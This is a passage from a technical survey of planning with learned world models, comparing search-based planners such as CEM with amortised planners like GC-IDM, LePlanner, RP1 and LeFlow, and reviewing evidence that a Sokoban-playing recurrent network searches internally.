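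If each plan spreads the remaining distance evenly over its 25 commands, a robot that replans after every 5 covers a fifth of that distance each time. After ten plans, which use up the budget of 50 commands, $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the original distance remains. If the plans leave more of the movement until the end, the robot covers less distance.

Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They traced it in a learned controller that refines its plans by rolling them out in LeWorldModel. In one example, the goal was only 5 commands away. The table compares the predicted distance to the goal at five points along two plans.

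| Commands executed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late plan | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Prompt plan | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

A cost based on the last column is the same for both plans. After training with such a cost, the controller succeeded in 88% of episodes when it executed whole plans, but in only 52% when it replanned every 5 commands.

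More time did not help. Bansal and colleagues found that the distance $D_n$ after $n$ plans approximately followed

$$D_{n+1} = 0.579\,D_n + 0.041 .$$

Each plan removes about 42% of the remaining distance but adds a fixed error of 0.041. The distance therefore settles at $0.041 / (1 - 0.579)$, or about 0.097, however long the robot continues. Raising the budget from 50 commands to 100 and then 200 left success at about 50%. Success with the short interval rose to 94% when the controller was trained to reach each goal as early as the recorded episode had.

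These measurements concern the learned controller, so the explanation for CEM is an inference, but experiments on planners support it. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* studied planners that replan before finishing each plan, using models similar to LeWorldModel. Scoring each plan by the predicted state at the next replanning time, instead of at the end of the plan, repaired performance on Push-T and Two-Room. *LeHami* (2026) instead shortens the planning horizon as the episode advances, because a fixed horizon would leave the goal "perpetually H steps away".

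Scoring plans earlier can still fail when a robot has to move away from the goal before approaching it. The cost needs to reward the first part of that detour. On a version of Two-Room with a distant door, the best early-scoring cost that Vesessook and Yang tried succeeded in only 26.5% of episodes. Planning through intermediate waypoints raised success to between 79% and 93%.

### What frequent replanning explains

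Nguyen and colleagues give frequent replanning much of the credit for GC-IDM's success. In a 50-command episode, GC-IDM looks at the scene 50 times and CEM only twice. If $\epsilon_t$ is the error in command $t$ and $L$ limits how strongly a command can affect the next state, they bound the deviation over 25 commands without a new look by

$$L \sum_{t=1}^{25} \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert .$$

With a new observation after every command, the second bound is $L \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert$ for each step. It treats each observation as a fresh start, so it doesn't account for a bad push that may already have moved the block somewhere difficult, although the network can at least respond to the new position.

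If this were the whole explanation, CEM should also improve when it replans more often, but on Push-T it did much worse. GC-IDM also has a fixed deadline, which could explain the difference. Its input $h$ counts down with each command, while CEM's deadline keeps moving. To separate the effect of the fixed deadline from that of frequent replanning, one could run CEM with a shrinking horizon and a short replanning interval, or make GC-IDM commit to several commands at a time.

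When Nguyen and colleagues trained the network only on goals one command away, success fell to 34% in Two-Room and 35% on Push-T. This training made the countdown useless, but it also left out distant goals, and either change could explain the drop.

Changing the budget while keeping the goals 25 commands away gives a better clue. On Push-T, GC-IDM succeeded in 93% of episodes with a budget of 25 commands, 84.5% with 50 and 75% with 100. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall at long budgets to the countdown being capped at a starting value of 50. This cap does not explain the drop between 25 and 50. With a budget of 25, the countdown exactly matches the time the demonstrator took, which gives the network useful information that a robot would not normally have.

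Frequent replanning can still help a search. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested two other world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, by executing the plans considered during search. On a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, even though the top-scoring plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. Zhang and Li partly attribute this success to replanning from new observations. But *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that repeated planning moves the robot towards its goal only if a smaller distance between encodings reflects real progress.

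### Why accurate prediction does not fix distances

The choice of objective also affects success. In Two-Room, Sommer and Schilling's learned value function raised CEM's success rate from 84% to 100%, the same as GC-IDM's. CEM had done worse using the distance between encodings because that distance did not sufficiently reflect the wall.

A more accurate predictor would not necessarily help. Suppose the current state is encoded as $(0,0)$, one goal as $(1,0)$ and another as $(0,2)$, so the first goal is closer. If we multiply the first number in every encoding by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, its predictions are as accurate as before, but the first goal is now at distance 10 and the second is still at distance 2.

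Sommer and Schilling prove the general result. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, $E$ the encoder and $p$ the predictor. The new pair

$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad p_A(z, a) = A\,p(A^{-1}z, a)$$

predicts perfectly whenever the original pair does. Yet if the directions from the current state to two goals are different and not exactly opposite, a suitable choice of $A$ can make either goal the closer one, by any factor. Perfect prediction therefore leaves open which goal is nearer.

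LeWorldModel's training objective limits this freedom somewhat by pushing the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, which rules out simple stretching. But nonlinear changes of coordinates can still preserve that distribution while altering the distances within it, and nothing in the objective ties distance to the number of steps between states. Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, while the number of steps can differ. For example, a robot can knock a block off a table in one movement and have no way to put it back.

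A learned value function also has errors. On Reacher, using one as the search objective lowered CEM's success rate from 98.7% to 88% at the looser of two tolerances and from 80.3% to 63.3% at the tighter one. The right objective for search therefore depends on the task, and comparing GC-IDM with CEM under a single objective can understate how well search can perform.

### Finding out why a search failed

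Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, developed a test that distinguishes search failures from scoring failures. They took problems with a known solution and computed that solution's cost in the world model. If the known solution had a lower cost than every plan CEM tried, they counted a search failure, because CEM would have chosen the solution if it had found it. Otherwise, they counted a scoring failure.

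With DINO-WM on Push-T, search failures accounted for 17 of 20 failures in the first set of problems and 29 of 34 in the official test episodes. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. When Jia and colleagues applied the distance to images of the real outcomes on Metaworld, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Applied to predicted outcomes, it scored only 0.54, so the predictions caused most of the trouble there.

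A search four times larger reduced the real distance to the goal only where search failures were common. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' results with LeWorldModel, where extra search overtook GC-IDM only on Push-T. But the type of failure also depends on the world model. When Jia and colleagues stored the Push-T models with lower numerical precision, most failures became scoring failures.

### The role of demonstrations

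The training data also favour GC-IDM. Push-T comes with about 20,000 expert episodes. The Reacher episodes come from a trained reinforcement learning policy, and the OGBench-Cube episodes from a program written to collect useful demonstrations. The program that recorded the Two-Room episodes always heads for the door when the target is in the other room, so GC-IDM can learn the detour by copying it. CEM uses the same recordings only through the world model, which learns what each command does but not which route to take. Sommer and Schilling's value function also learns from recorded routes, which may be why it helps CEM so much in Two-Room.

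Maes and colleagues designed LeWorldModel to learn from any recordings that cover the environment well, including exploratory ones. Aimless recordings would probably hurt GC-IDM's performance more, because it is trained to predict the demonstrator's own commands. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but they varied the amount of data. In Two-Room, GC-IDM reached 87% success with 1% of the episodes and 100% with 5%. On Push-T, its success rate was 58.5% with 5% of the episodes, 78% with half and 85% with all of them, so more demonstrations might raise it further.

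Good demonstrations can beat search even without a trained network. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded command sequences whose start and end positions best matched each new task, and executed their average. This solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the world model to choose among the retrieved sequences solved at most 87. Some of GC-IDM's advantage over CEM may also come from copying successful behaviour, which avoids relying on a flawed model to rank plans.

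### Exchanging training compute for test compute

GC-IDM is one example of replacing search with training, but it does not show how much search a given amount of training can replace in general. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made an early measurement of this trade-off using Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones also varied the size of the tree search at test time from 1 to 512 nodes.

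For the same playing strength, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times more test compute, down to a search of a single node. If $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the two amounts of compute, this means

$$C_{\text{test}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}.$$

Replacing a 64-node search with a single node would therefore take about 34 times as much training compute. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many games the program will play.

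Jones had expected search at test time to need much less compute than training. Jones suggests that the two differ because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

The rate may not carry over to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength grew much more slowly with training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's small-board Hex data, so replacing the same amount of search might take more training in those games.

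The newer results with LeWorldModel suggest that how much search a network can replace also varies between control tasks. In Two-Room and on Reacher, GC-IDM with a single layer succeeded almost every time, and CEM did not match it even with 30,000 rollouts per plan. On Push-T, both a larger network and a larger search still improved success. GC-IDM rose from 70.5% with one layer to 87.5% with five, while CEM reached 90% at its best.

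## Planners that keep some search

On Push-T, a larger network improved GC-IDM and a larger search improved CEM, so a planner that combines learning with some search might do better than either. In these partly amortised planners, the network can guide an ordinary search, replace the rule a search uses to improve its plans, or generate complete plans to be compared using the world model.

### Guiding a search with a policy or value function

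On each pass down the tree, Monte Carlo tree search has to decide which move to try next. It picks the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the average result of the move so far and $U$ is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero multiplies the bonus by the probability $P(s,a)$ that the policy network gives the move:

$$U(s,a) = c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

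where $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. A move with a probability of 50% needs 49 visits before its bonus falls to that of an untried move with a probability of 1%.

The search can override the policy because the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the average result matters more. But this takes many visits. With only ten, the search may never try a good move to which the policy gives a low probability.

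*Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) points out that small searches also cause trouble in training. AlphaZero trains its policy on the search's visit counts. If most moves are bad and the search has only a few visits, it spends most of them on bad moves. Training then makes those moves more probable, and the next search tries them again.

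Their alternative, SAVE, trains a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ to predict the value of each action, and the search treats this prediction as the result of one earlier visit:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{Q_\theta(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N(s,a)-1} R_i(s,a)}{N(s,a)},$$

where $R_i$ is the return from simulation $i$ and the count $N$ starts at 1. If the network predicts 0.8 for an action and three simulations all return 0, the estimate falls to 0.2.

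SAVE trains the network partly by Q-learning, which uses the rewards that the program actually receives. This is not enough by itself. Suppose the network overrates an action. The search discovers the mistake and the program plays something else, so Q-learning never sees the overrated action fail and does not correct its value. SAVE therefore adds an amortisation loss that passes on what the search found:

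$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_a p_{\text{search}}(a) \log p_\theta(a).$$

Here $p_{\text{search}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the action values after and before the search, converted into probabilities.

Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on block-stacking tasks with up to tens of thousands of possible actions at each step. With ten simulations per action, it did far better than a plain tree search with 1,000. When they trained it without the amortisation loss, its performance collapsed once they switched the search off. On two of the three tasks, this version also did worse when it searched more than in training, because the search relied on poor value estimates for the states it reached. The experiments used a perfect simulator, so the errors came from the value function, not the model.

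Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combine the same ingredients for continuous motor commands. Their system learns a world model, a reward predictor, a value function $Q$ and a policy together. At test time, it looks for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r_h + \gamma^H Q(\hat z_H, a_H),$$

where $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ is a discount. The horizon $H$ is only three steps, and the value function estimates everything that happens afterwards. To choose an action, the planner works as follows:

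1. Start from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step.
2. Draw 512 candidate plans, 24 of them from the policy and the rest from bell curves around the current plan.
3. Score all the candidates in the world model and move the bell curves towards a weighted average of the best 64.
4. Repeat for six rounds in all, or eight if the robot has 20 or more action components.
5. Execute the first action and plan again.

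TD-MPC2 makes $512 \times 6 \times 3 = 9{,}216$ predictor calls over six rounds to choose a single action. CEM in LeWorldModel, which executes whole plans, makes 1,800 per command. TD-MPC2's decisions therefore still take a lot of computation, but its learned parts let a search only three steps deep handle difficult bodies, including a simulated dog with 38 action components.

Using the same settings for all 104 tasks, TD-MPC2 outperformed both DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method in each of the four groups of tasks. On a task of picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of training. Hansen and colleagues also trained a single 317-million-parameter network on 80 tasks, which took about 33 days on one consumer graphics card. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest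 model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

TD-MPC2 has a version of the problem that SAVE's amortisation loss addresses. According to *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), its value function persistently overestimates future rewards. The planner chooses the actions that enter the stored experience, but the value function estimates how well the policy would do. When the policy favours an overrated action that the planner avoids, the experience contains nothing to correct the estimate, and planning then amplifies the error. The proposed fix takes fewer than ten lines of code and keeps the policy close to the planner:

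$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ Q(z,a) \right] - \alpha \mathcal{H}[\pi] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ \log \mu(a \mid z) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ rewards varied actions and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action in that state. The last term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. It has much the same purpose as the cloning term that Byravan and colleagues added to MPO. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) starts from this loss and also changes how the critic learns and which value the planner uses at the end of a rollout.

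The value function can also underestimate actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2's value function on the actions of a stronger policy for the running dog. When trained without search, the value function gave nearly the same low value to every episode. When trained with search, it still underestimated the actions, but by much less, probably because the planner's random samples had included actions that TD-MPC2's own policy would not have proposed.

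At test time, TD-MPC2's search can reject bad actions proposed by the policy if the harm shows up within three steps. Beyond that, the search relies on the value function and can't detect errors in it.

### Learning how to improve a plan

Gradient-based planning applies a fixed formula, such as subtracting a quarter of the gradient in the $x^2$ example. Marino and colleagues replaced the formula with a network that receives the gradient and decides what to do with it:

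$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{J}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the mean and variance of the next action, and $\mathcal{J}$ combines the critic's estimate with a bonus for varied actions. The same network runs five times per action and can learn to take large steps early and small ones later. The network was about ten times as efficient as Adam or CEM at maximising $\mathcal{J}$.

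On a standard collection of simulated robots, this method matched or beat an ordinary policy network on every task. Much of the benefit seems to come from the network's ability to reach different good actions from different random starting points, while an ordinary policy whose action distribution is a single bell curve centres on one. When Marino and colleagues gave the ordinary policy a distribution with several peaks, it closed part of the gap on two robots but still performed poorly on a third.

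Because the gradient is an input, the network can also respond to an objective it was not trained on. Marino and colleagues trained it with a model-free critic on a running robot, then switched to value estimates that used a learned model. Its performance immediately matched that of an agent trained with the model. An ordinary policy network could not respond to this switch without further training, because it receives no information about the objective when it acts.

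This method improves only the next action. RP1, the planner that Sommer and Schilling built for LeWorldModel, improves a whole plan of 25 commands. It starts with a plan of all zeros and repeats the update

$$y_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}(y_k + \Delta_k), \qquad \Delta_k = f_\theta(y_k, v_k, g_k).$$

Here $y_k$ is the plan after $k$ updates, $v_k$ is a learned value function's estimate of the remaining cost at the end of the rollout, and $g_k$ is its gradient with respect to the plan. Clipping keeps each command within 2.5 standard deviations of the average in the recordings. The network learns about the task only through $v_k$ and $g_k$. It doesn't receive the current encoding or the goal, so it cannot simply memorise which commands suit which goal.

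The initial evaluation and eight updates require nine rollouts, or 45 predictor calls. Training backpropagates through the frozen world model and adjusts $f_\theta$ to lower the estimated cost of the final plan, with some weight on the intermediate plans. The table gives success rates in LeWorldModel.

| Task | RP1 | CEM, same value function | CEM, distance between encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, goals 25 steps away | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.0% |
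| Two-Room, 100 steps | 99.3% | 73.0% | 13.3% |
| Reacher, looser tolerance | 100.0% | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| Reacher, tighter tolerance | 95.3% | 63.3% | 80.3% |
| OGBench-Cube, 25 steps | 92.7% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| OGBench-Cube, 100 steps | 85.3% | 77.7% | 58.0% |

RP1 beats CEM even when both use the same value function, except on nearby goals in Two-Room. This is surprising because RP1 uses a thousandth as many rollouts. Either CEM failed to find plans with an estimated cost as low as RP1's, or it found plans whose cost the value function underestimated. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

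Sommer and Schilling also tested a learned update that imitates a larger MPPI search. Its success rate was 92.7% for distant goals in Two-Room but only 46.7% on Reacher with the tighter tolerance. On OGBench-Cube with nearby goals, it succeeded in 64% of episodes, compared with 56% for doing nothing. In these tests, training on the plan's outcome worked better than copying another planner's steps.

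RP1's results do not include Push-T, the task on which search has helped most. Its network was trained only on recordings, but Sommer and Schilling chose which saved version to use by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, world model and goal distance. A team with only a physical robot could not easily do the same.

RP1 used a thousandth as many rollouts as CEM, but a single planner ran only 13 times faster because a graphics processor can run many of CEM's candidates in parallel. When 50 planners shared the processor, RP1 was 67 times faster than CEM.

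### LePlanner and its deadline

Bansal and colleagues give their network more information. LePlanner is a transformer with 6.8 million parameters that receives the last three encodings, the commands between them and the goal. It proposes a plan of five blocks, each with five commands, and then improves it three times:

1. Roll the plan out in the frozen world model.
2. For each block, compute the predicted encoding, its difference from the goal and the distance.
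3. Pass these to the transformer, which corrects all five blocks together.

The initial plan and the three corrected plans each need a five-step rollout, so a decision takes $4 \times 5 = 20$ predictor calls. CEM needs 2,250 times as many. Training took about 89 minutes on a laptop.

An earlier version learned to put off reaching the goal, because its loss measured only the distance at the end of the plan. The final version uses the time that the recorded episode took. If $d_j$ is the predicted distance to the goal after block $j$, and the recording reached the goal after $q$ of the $H$ blocks, the loss is

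$$\mathcal{L} = d_q + \frac{\lambda}{H-q} \sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j.$$

The first term rewards arriving at the goal on time, and the second rewards staying there. For the goal one block away in the earlier example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.106 for the late plan and 0.022 for the plan that arrives promptly. The old loss was 0.014 for both. LePlanner uses $q$ only in training, so unlike GC-IDM, it does not need the number of remaining commands when it acts.

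Bansal and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that the arrival term alone fixed the problem. The term for staying reduced drift after arrival, but never enough to change the success rate measurably.

LePlanner succeeded in 100% of episodes on Two-Room and Reacher, 94% on Push-T and 82% on OGBench-Cube when it replanned after every 5 commands. With whole plans of 25 commands, it stayed at 100% on Two-Room and Reacher, and reached 88% on Push-T and 92% on OGBench-Cube. Whole episodes ran 3 to 49 times faster than with CEM, depending on the task and the replanning interval.

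LePlanner's average success rate on Push-T, 94.5% over eleven sets of episodes, is a better guide to its performance than the headline 98%. Bansal and colleagues had planned to report the first set on which it exceeded 96% with both replanning intervals. No set met that condition, so they reported the best pair of results, 98% and 92%. When LePlanner carried out each plan in full, its average was 87.5%. Its 92% on OGBench-Cube may also be lucky, since its results with full plans ranged from 76% to 92% over six sets. Its advantage over CEM on that task varied less, from 12 to 24 percentage points when both planners were tested on the same episodes.

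Applying a learned update more times at test time does not reliably improve the plan. LePlanner was trained with three corrections. When Bansal and colleagues ran more, the predicted cost fell through the fifth correction and rose from the sixth onwards, and the plan never settled. RP1 did not improve noticeably beyond eight updates.

Both planners use the world model's feedback to revise their plans, but they return the last plan even if an earlier one had a lower predicted cost. Returning the plan with the lowest predicted cost would require no extra rollouts, because both planners have already evaluated every version.

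### Generating candidates and checking them

Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, use the world model to choose among finished plans. Their planner first generates a path of encodings and then works out the commands:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image, and fix them as the two ends of the path.
2. Generate the four encodings in between by flow matching, which takes 16 passes through a network. Do this for 64 paths in parallel.
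3. Use an inverse dynamics model to turn each step of each path into a block of five commands.
4. Roll out the commands in the world model, starting from the current encoding.
5. Execute the plan whose rollout ends closest to the goal.

The early version of GC-IDM failed in Two-Room because it used a straight line between start and goal. Step 2 replaces that line with a path learned from recordings, which can go through the door. The generated path always ends at the goal, whether or not the robot can follow it, so the rollout in step 4 tests the path by predicting where the commands lead. Checking 64 plans takes $64 \times 5 = 320$ predictor calls.

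LeFlow's networks train on the recorded paths and commands, and an additional loss penalises generated steps that the world model cannot reproduce. Removing this loss made little difference. Success stayed at 96.5% on Push-T and fell from 87.5% to 85.5% on Reacher, a difference of four episodes out of 200.

In the main comparison, LeFlow averaged 100% in Two-Room, 95.2% on Push-T, 86.8% on Reacher and 100% on OGBench-Cube. It ran whole episodes 4.5 to 14 times faster than CEM. Training on 80% of the episodes and testing on the rest gave similar results.

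Other versions of the planner help to explain where this success comes from. Each result below covers 200 episodes.

| Version | Push-T | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full LeFlow, best of 64 paths | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| First path generated, no check | 94.0% | 77.0% |
| Commands generated directly, best of 64 | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| One path predicted by regression, no check | 95.5% | 83.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that generating varied paths works better than regression, because several good routes may connect the same start and goal. But only the full planner chose among several candidates. Without the world model's check, a single generated path did worse than the regression path on both tasks, so the variety is useful mainly because it lets the planner use the world model to select a path. The check clearly helped on Reacher, but on Push-T the differences are only a few episodes either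 way.

LeFlow does not yet work well for long plans. When Huang and colleagues trained versions for longer plans on Push-T, success fell from 94% with five blocks to 32% with 10 and 6% with 20. Longer paths are harder to generate, and the rollouts that check them accumulate more prediction error.

### How the designs compare

The table compares planners on LeWorldModel's tasks, with TD-MPC2 for reference. The second column also gives the number of predictor calls that must run in sequence, which limits speed on parallel hardware. Success rates are listed in the order Two-Room, Push-T, Reacher and OGBench-Cube.

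| Planner | Predictor calls per plan (in sequence) | Success, % | Training | If the world model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 45,000 (150) | 82 / 89 / 68 / 73 | none | works unchanged |
| GC-IDM | 0 | 100 / 84 / 99.7 / 99 | demonstrations | retrain for new encodings |
| LePlanner | 20 (20) | 100 / 94.5 / 100 / 82 | recordings, gradients through the model | retrain for new encodings |
| RP1 | 45 (45) | 100 / – / 95 / 93 | recordings, value function, simulator to select a version | retrain planner and value function |
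| LeFlow | 320 (5) | 100 / 95 / 87 / 100 | recordings of useful routes | retrain both networks |
| TD-MPC2 | 9,216 or more per action (18 or more) | different tasks | rewards and practice | model, policy and value function train together |

The results for CEM come from Huang and colleagues, and those for LePlanner use the shorter replanning interval. The planners ran on different episodes, and RP1's result on Reacher uses the tighter tolerance, so small differences between their results mean little. CEM is also a weak baseline with the usual cost function, as the experiments with replanning and learned values showed.

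Keeping some search has a clear advantage only on Push-T, where LePlanner and LeFlow both have success rates of about 95%, ten points above GC-IDM. On the other three tasks, GC-IDM succeeds almost every time without using the world model, and LeFlow does considerably worse than GC-IDM on Reacher. GC-IDM observes the scene after every command, which may help it on Reacher.

CEM is the only planner in the table that can use a new world model without further training. RP1 also needs retraining when the distance to the goal changes. Huang and colleagues adapted LeFlow's design to a second world model, DINO-WM, by training a new planner. Because DINO-WM's encodings are much larger, they first trained a network to compress them. Extra computation at test time still improved LeFlow's results, from 78% of 50 Push-T problems solved with 64 candidates to 86% with 512. CEM solved 84% with 9,000 rollouts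 and took about 15 times as long as LeFlow with 512 candidates.

### When checking is cheaper than finding

The argument for generating and checking plans is that checking a plan takes much less computation than searching for one. In LeWorldModel, checking one plan takes 5 predictor calls, while finding one with CEM takes 45,000. If a network can suggest plausible plans, the world model is needed only to choose a good one.

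How well this works depends on the suggestions. Suppose each candidate has an independent probability $p$ of being good. At least one of $N$ candidates is then good with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

If each candidate independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is $1-(1-p)^{64}$. This is 96% when $p = 5\%$, but 0.6% when $p = 0.01\%$, which might be typical of random commands on a hard task. The planner can check so few candidates only because training has already raised $p$.

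Errors in the check make good suggestions even more important. Suppose the world model approves every good plan but also approves a bad one with probability $b$. The probability that an approved plan is actually good is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b} .$$

If $b = 1\%$, this is 84% for a network with $p = 5\%$ but only 9% for one with $p = 0.1\%$. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes the model's check, but does not change these percentages. A large number of candidates therefore cannot compensate for a bad proposal network unless the check is very accurate.

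The calculation also assumes that the candidates are not especially likely to exploit the world model's errors. This is reasonable for LeFlow, which learns mostly from recorded paths, but less so for RP1 and LePlanner. Their training lowers a cost that the world model computes, so it can reward plans that exploit those errors. Evaluating such a plan in the same model repeats the error. Sommer and Schilling found this on OGBench-Cube, where the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp, and further planning in that model could not reveal the mistake.

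To fix this, they ran the planner in the simulator, fine-tuned the world model on the results and retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the earlier model PLDM. LePlanner instead penalises commands that are unusual in the recordings. In a test with LePlanner's earlier loss, removing the penalty raised the share of unusual command blocks from 19% to 65% but did not change success on Push-T, so such commands are not always harmful.

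A faulty world model can also make a planner reject good plans. In one of LePlanner's Two-Room episodes, the predicted dot stopped at the wall while the real one went through the door. In the robot-arm experiments by Jia and colleagues, using the world model to choose among recorded command sequences worked much worse than averaging them.

A chess program can check moves with exact rules, but it needs more than one rollout to check a plan because the opponent can reply in different ways. If the opponent always has 30 legal replies, proving that a five-move plan forces checkmate means following $30^4 = 810{,}000$ lines. AlphaZero instead examines a small share of the replies and uses its value network to estimate the rest, so its check relies partly on learned estimates even though the rules are exact.

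## Networks that appear to search internally

CEM and tree search record a score for each candidate, so an engineer can watch them search. A fully amortised planner leaves no such record, but its network still does a lot of computing between input and output, and Millidge concedes that this could include a hidden search. Researchers have looked for one in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

### What would count as search

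CEM has four features that a network would have to share before we could say that it searches:

- It represents future states. Each rollout predicts where a plan leads.
- It evaluates alternatives. Every candidate plan gets a cost.
- It revises its plan. Each round draws new candidates around the best of the old ones.
- It gains from more steps. Extra rounds usually lower the predicted cost.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions.

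Having a plan does not necessarily mean that a network has searched for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the best. For example, someone who drives home by the usual route has a plan but may not have compared it with any other.

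In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) judge whether a network is planning by its behaviour. They expect a planner to handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and improve when given more time to compute. By this standard, a network that imitated a search almost perfectly would count as planning, however it produced its answers.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

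In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, MuZero solved fewer levels when it could not search. Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on the same game with model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a search to imitate. DRC is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next, and this memory has the same grid layout as the board. The standard version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move.

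After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network, which has no memory. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This gave the networks more computing time but no new information, because the board did not change. With the extra steps, DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

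A conventional search still did better when it had enough time. On the hardest levels, a nine-layer version of DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and examined why waiting helps. The network could solve some levels only if it first idled for six steps. Without the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in these levels, which can block the other boxes.

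The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to idle for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a "wait" action that reduced its reward less than moving did, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Most of the circling was therefore probably a way to get more time to compute, and only a small part accidental.

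### Reading the plan and changing it

Better results after a wait don't show what the network computes during it. Bush and colleagues used *probes* to look for plans. These are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction.

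Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, yet did far better than a similar probe given the board. Together, the predictions for all squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the routes matched its later behaviour more and more closely over the 15 extra passes. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked by an obstacle, then replaced it with a longer one. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the probes became accurate.

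A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can change the network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the probe implies.

Taufeeque and colleagues did this by making the smallest edit that gives a chosen direction a high score. If $h$ is the list of activations for a square, $p$ the probe's weights for that direction and $\alpha$ the desired score, the edited activations are

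$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p .$$

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The results justify the objection to probes. The probe for the agent's movements had an F1 score of 72, where 100 means no missed moves and no false alarms, but editing along it changed the agent's action as intended only 7% of the time. The probe for the boxes scored 86, and editing along it worked 49% of the time. Many of the failed edits called for a push that would have left a box stuck, which the network tended to avoid. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82%.

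Bush and colleagues tested edits to an agent's activations on 400 variants of hand-made levels, each with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. Adding the probe's directions to its activations made it walk the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and push a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Directions from random probes worked in at most 34% of levels.

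The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's movements. Edits to the network's record of the agent's path succeeded in over 90% of levels in Bush and colleagues' study, but in 7% of cases in Taufeeque and colleagues' study. Later work suggests that the results differ because this record affects the network's actions only while the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues edited the agent's walk towards the boxes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits throughout difficult levels.

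### How the network builds a route

That later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traces the computation in the network's weights. DRC's three layers store 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of them record parts of a path. One of these might be high if a box that reaches the square will later move right.

The network builds a route roughly as follows:

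1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. On each pass, it extends the segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it.
4. If two segments would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

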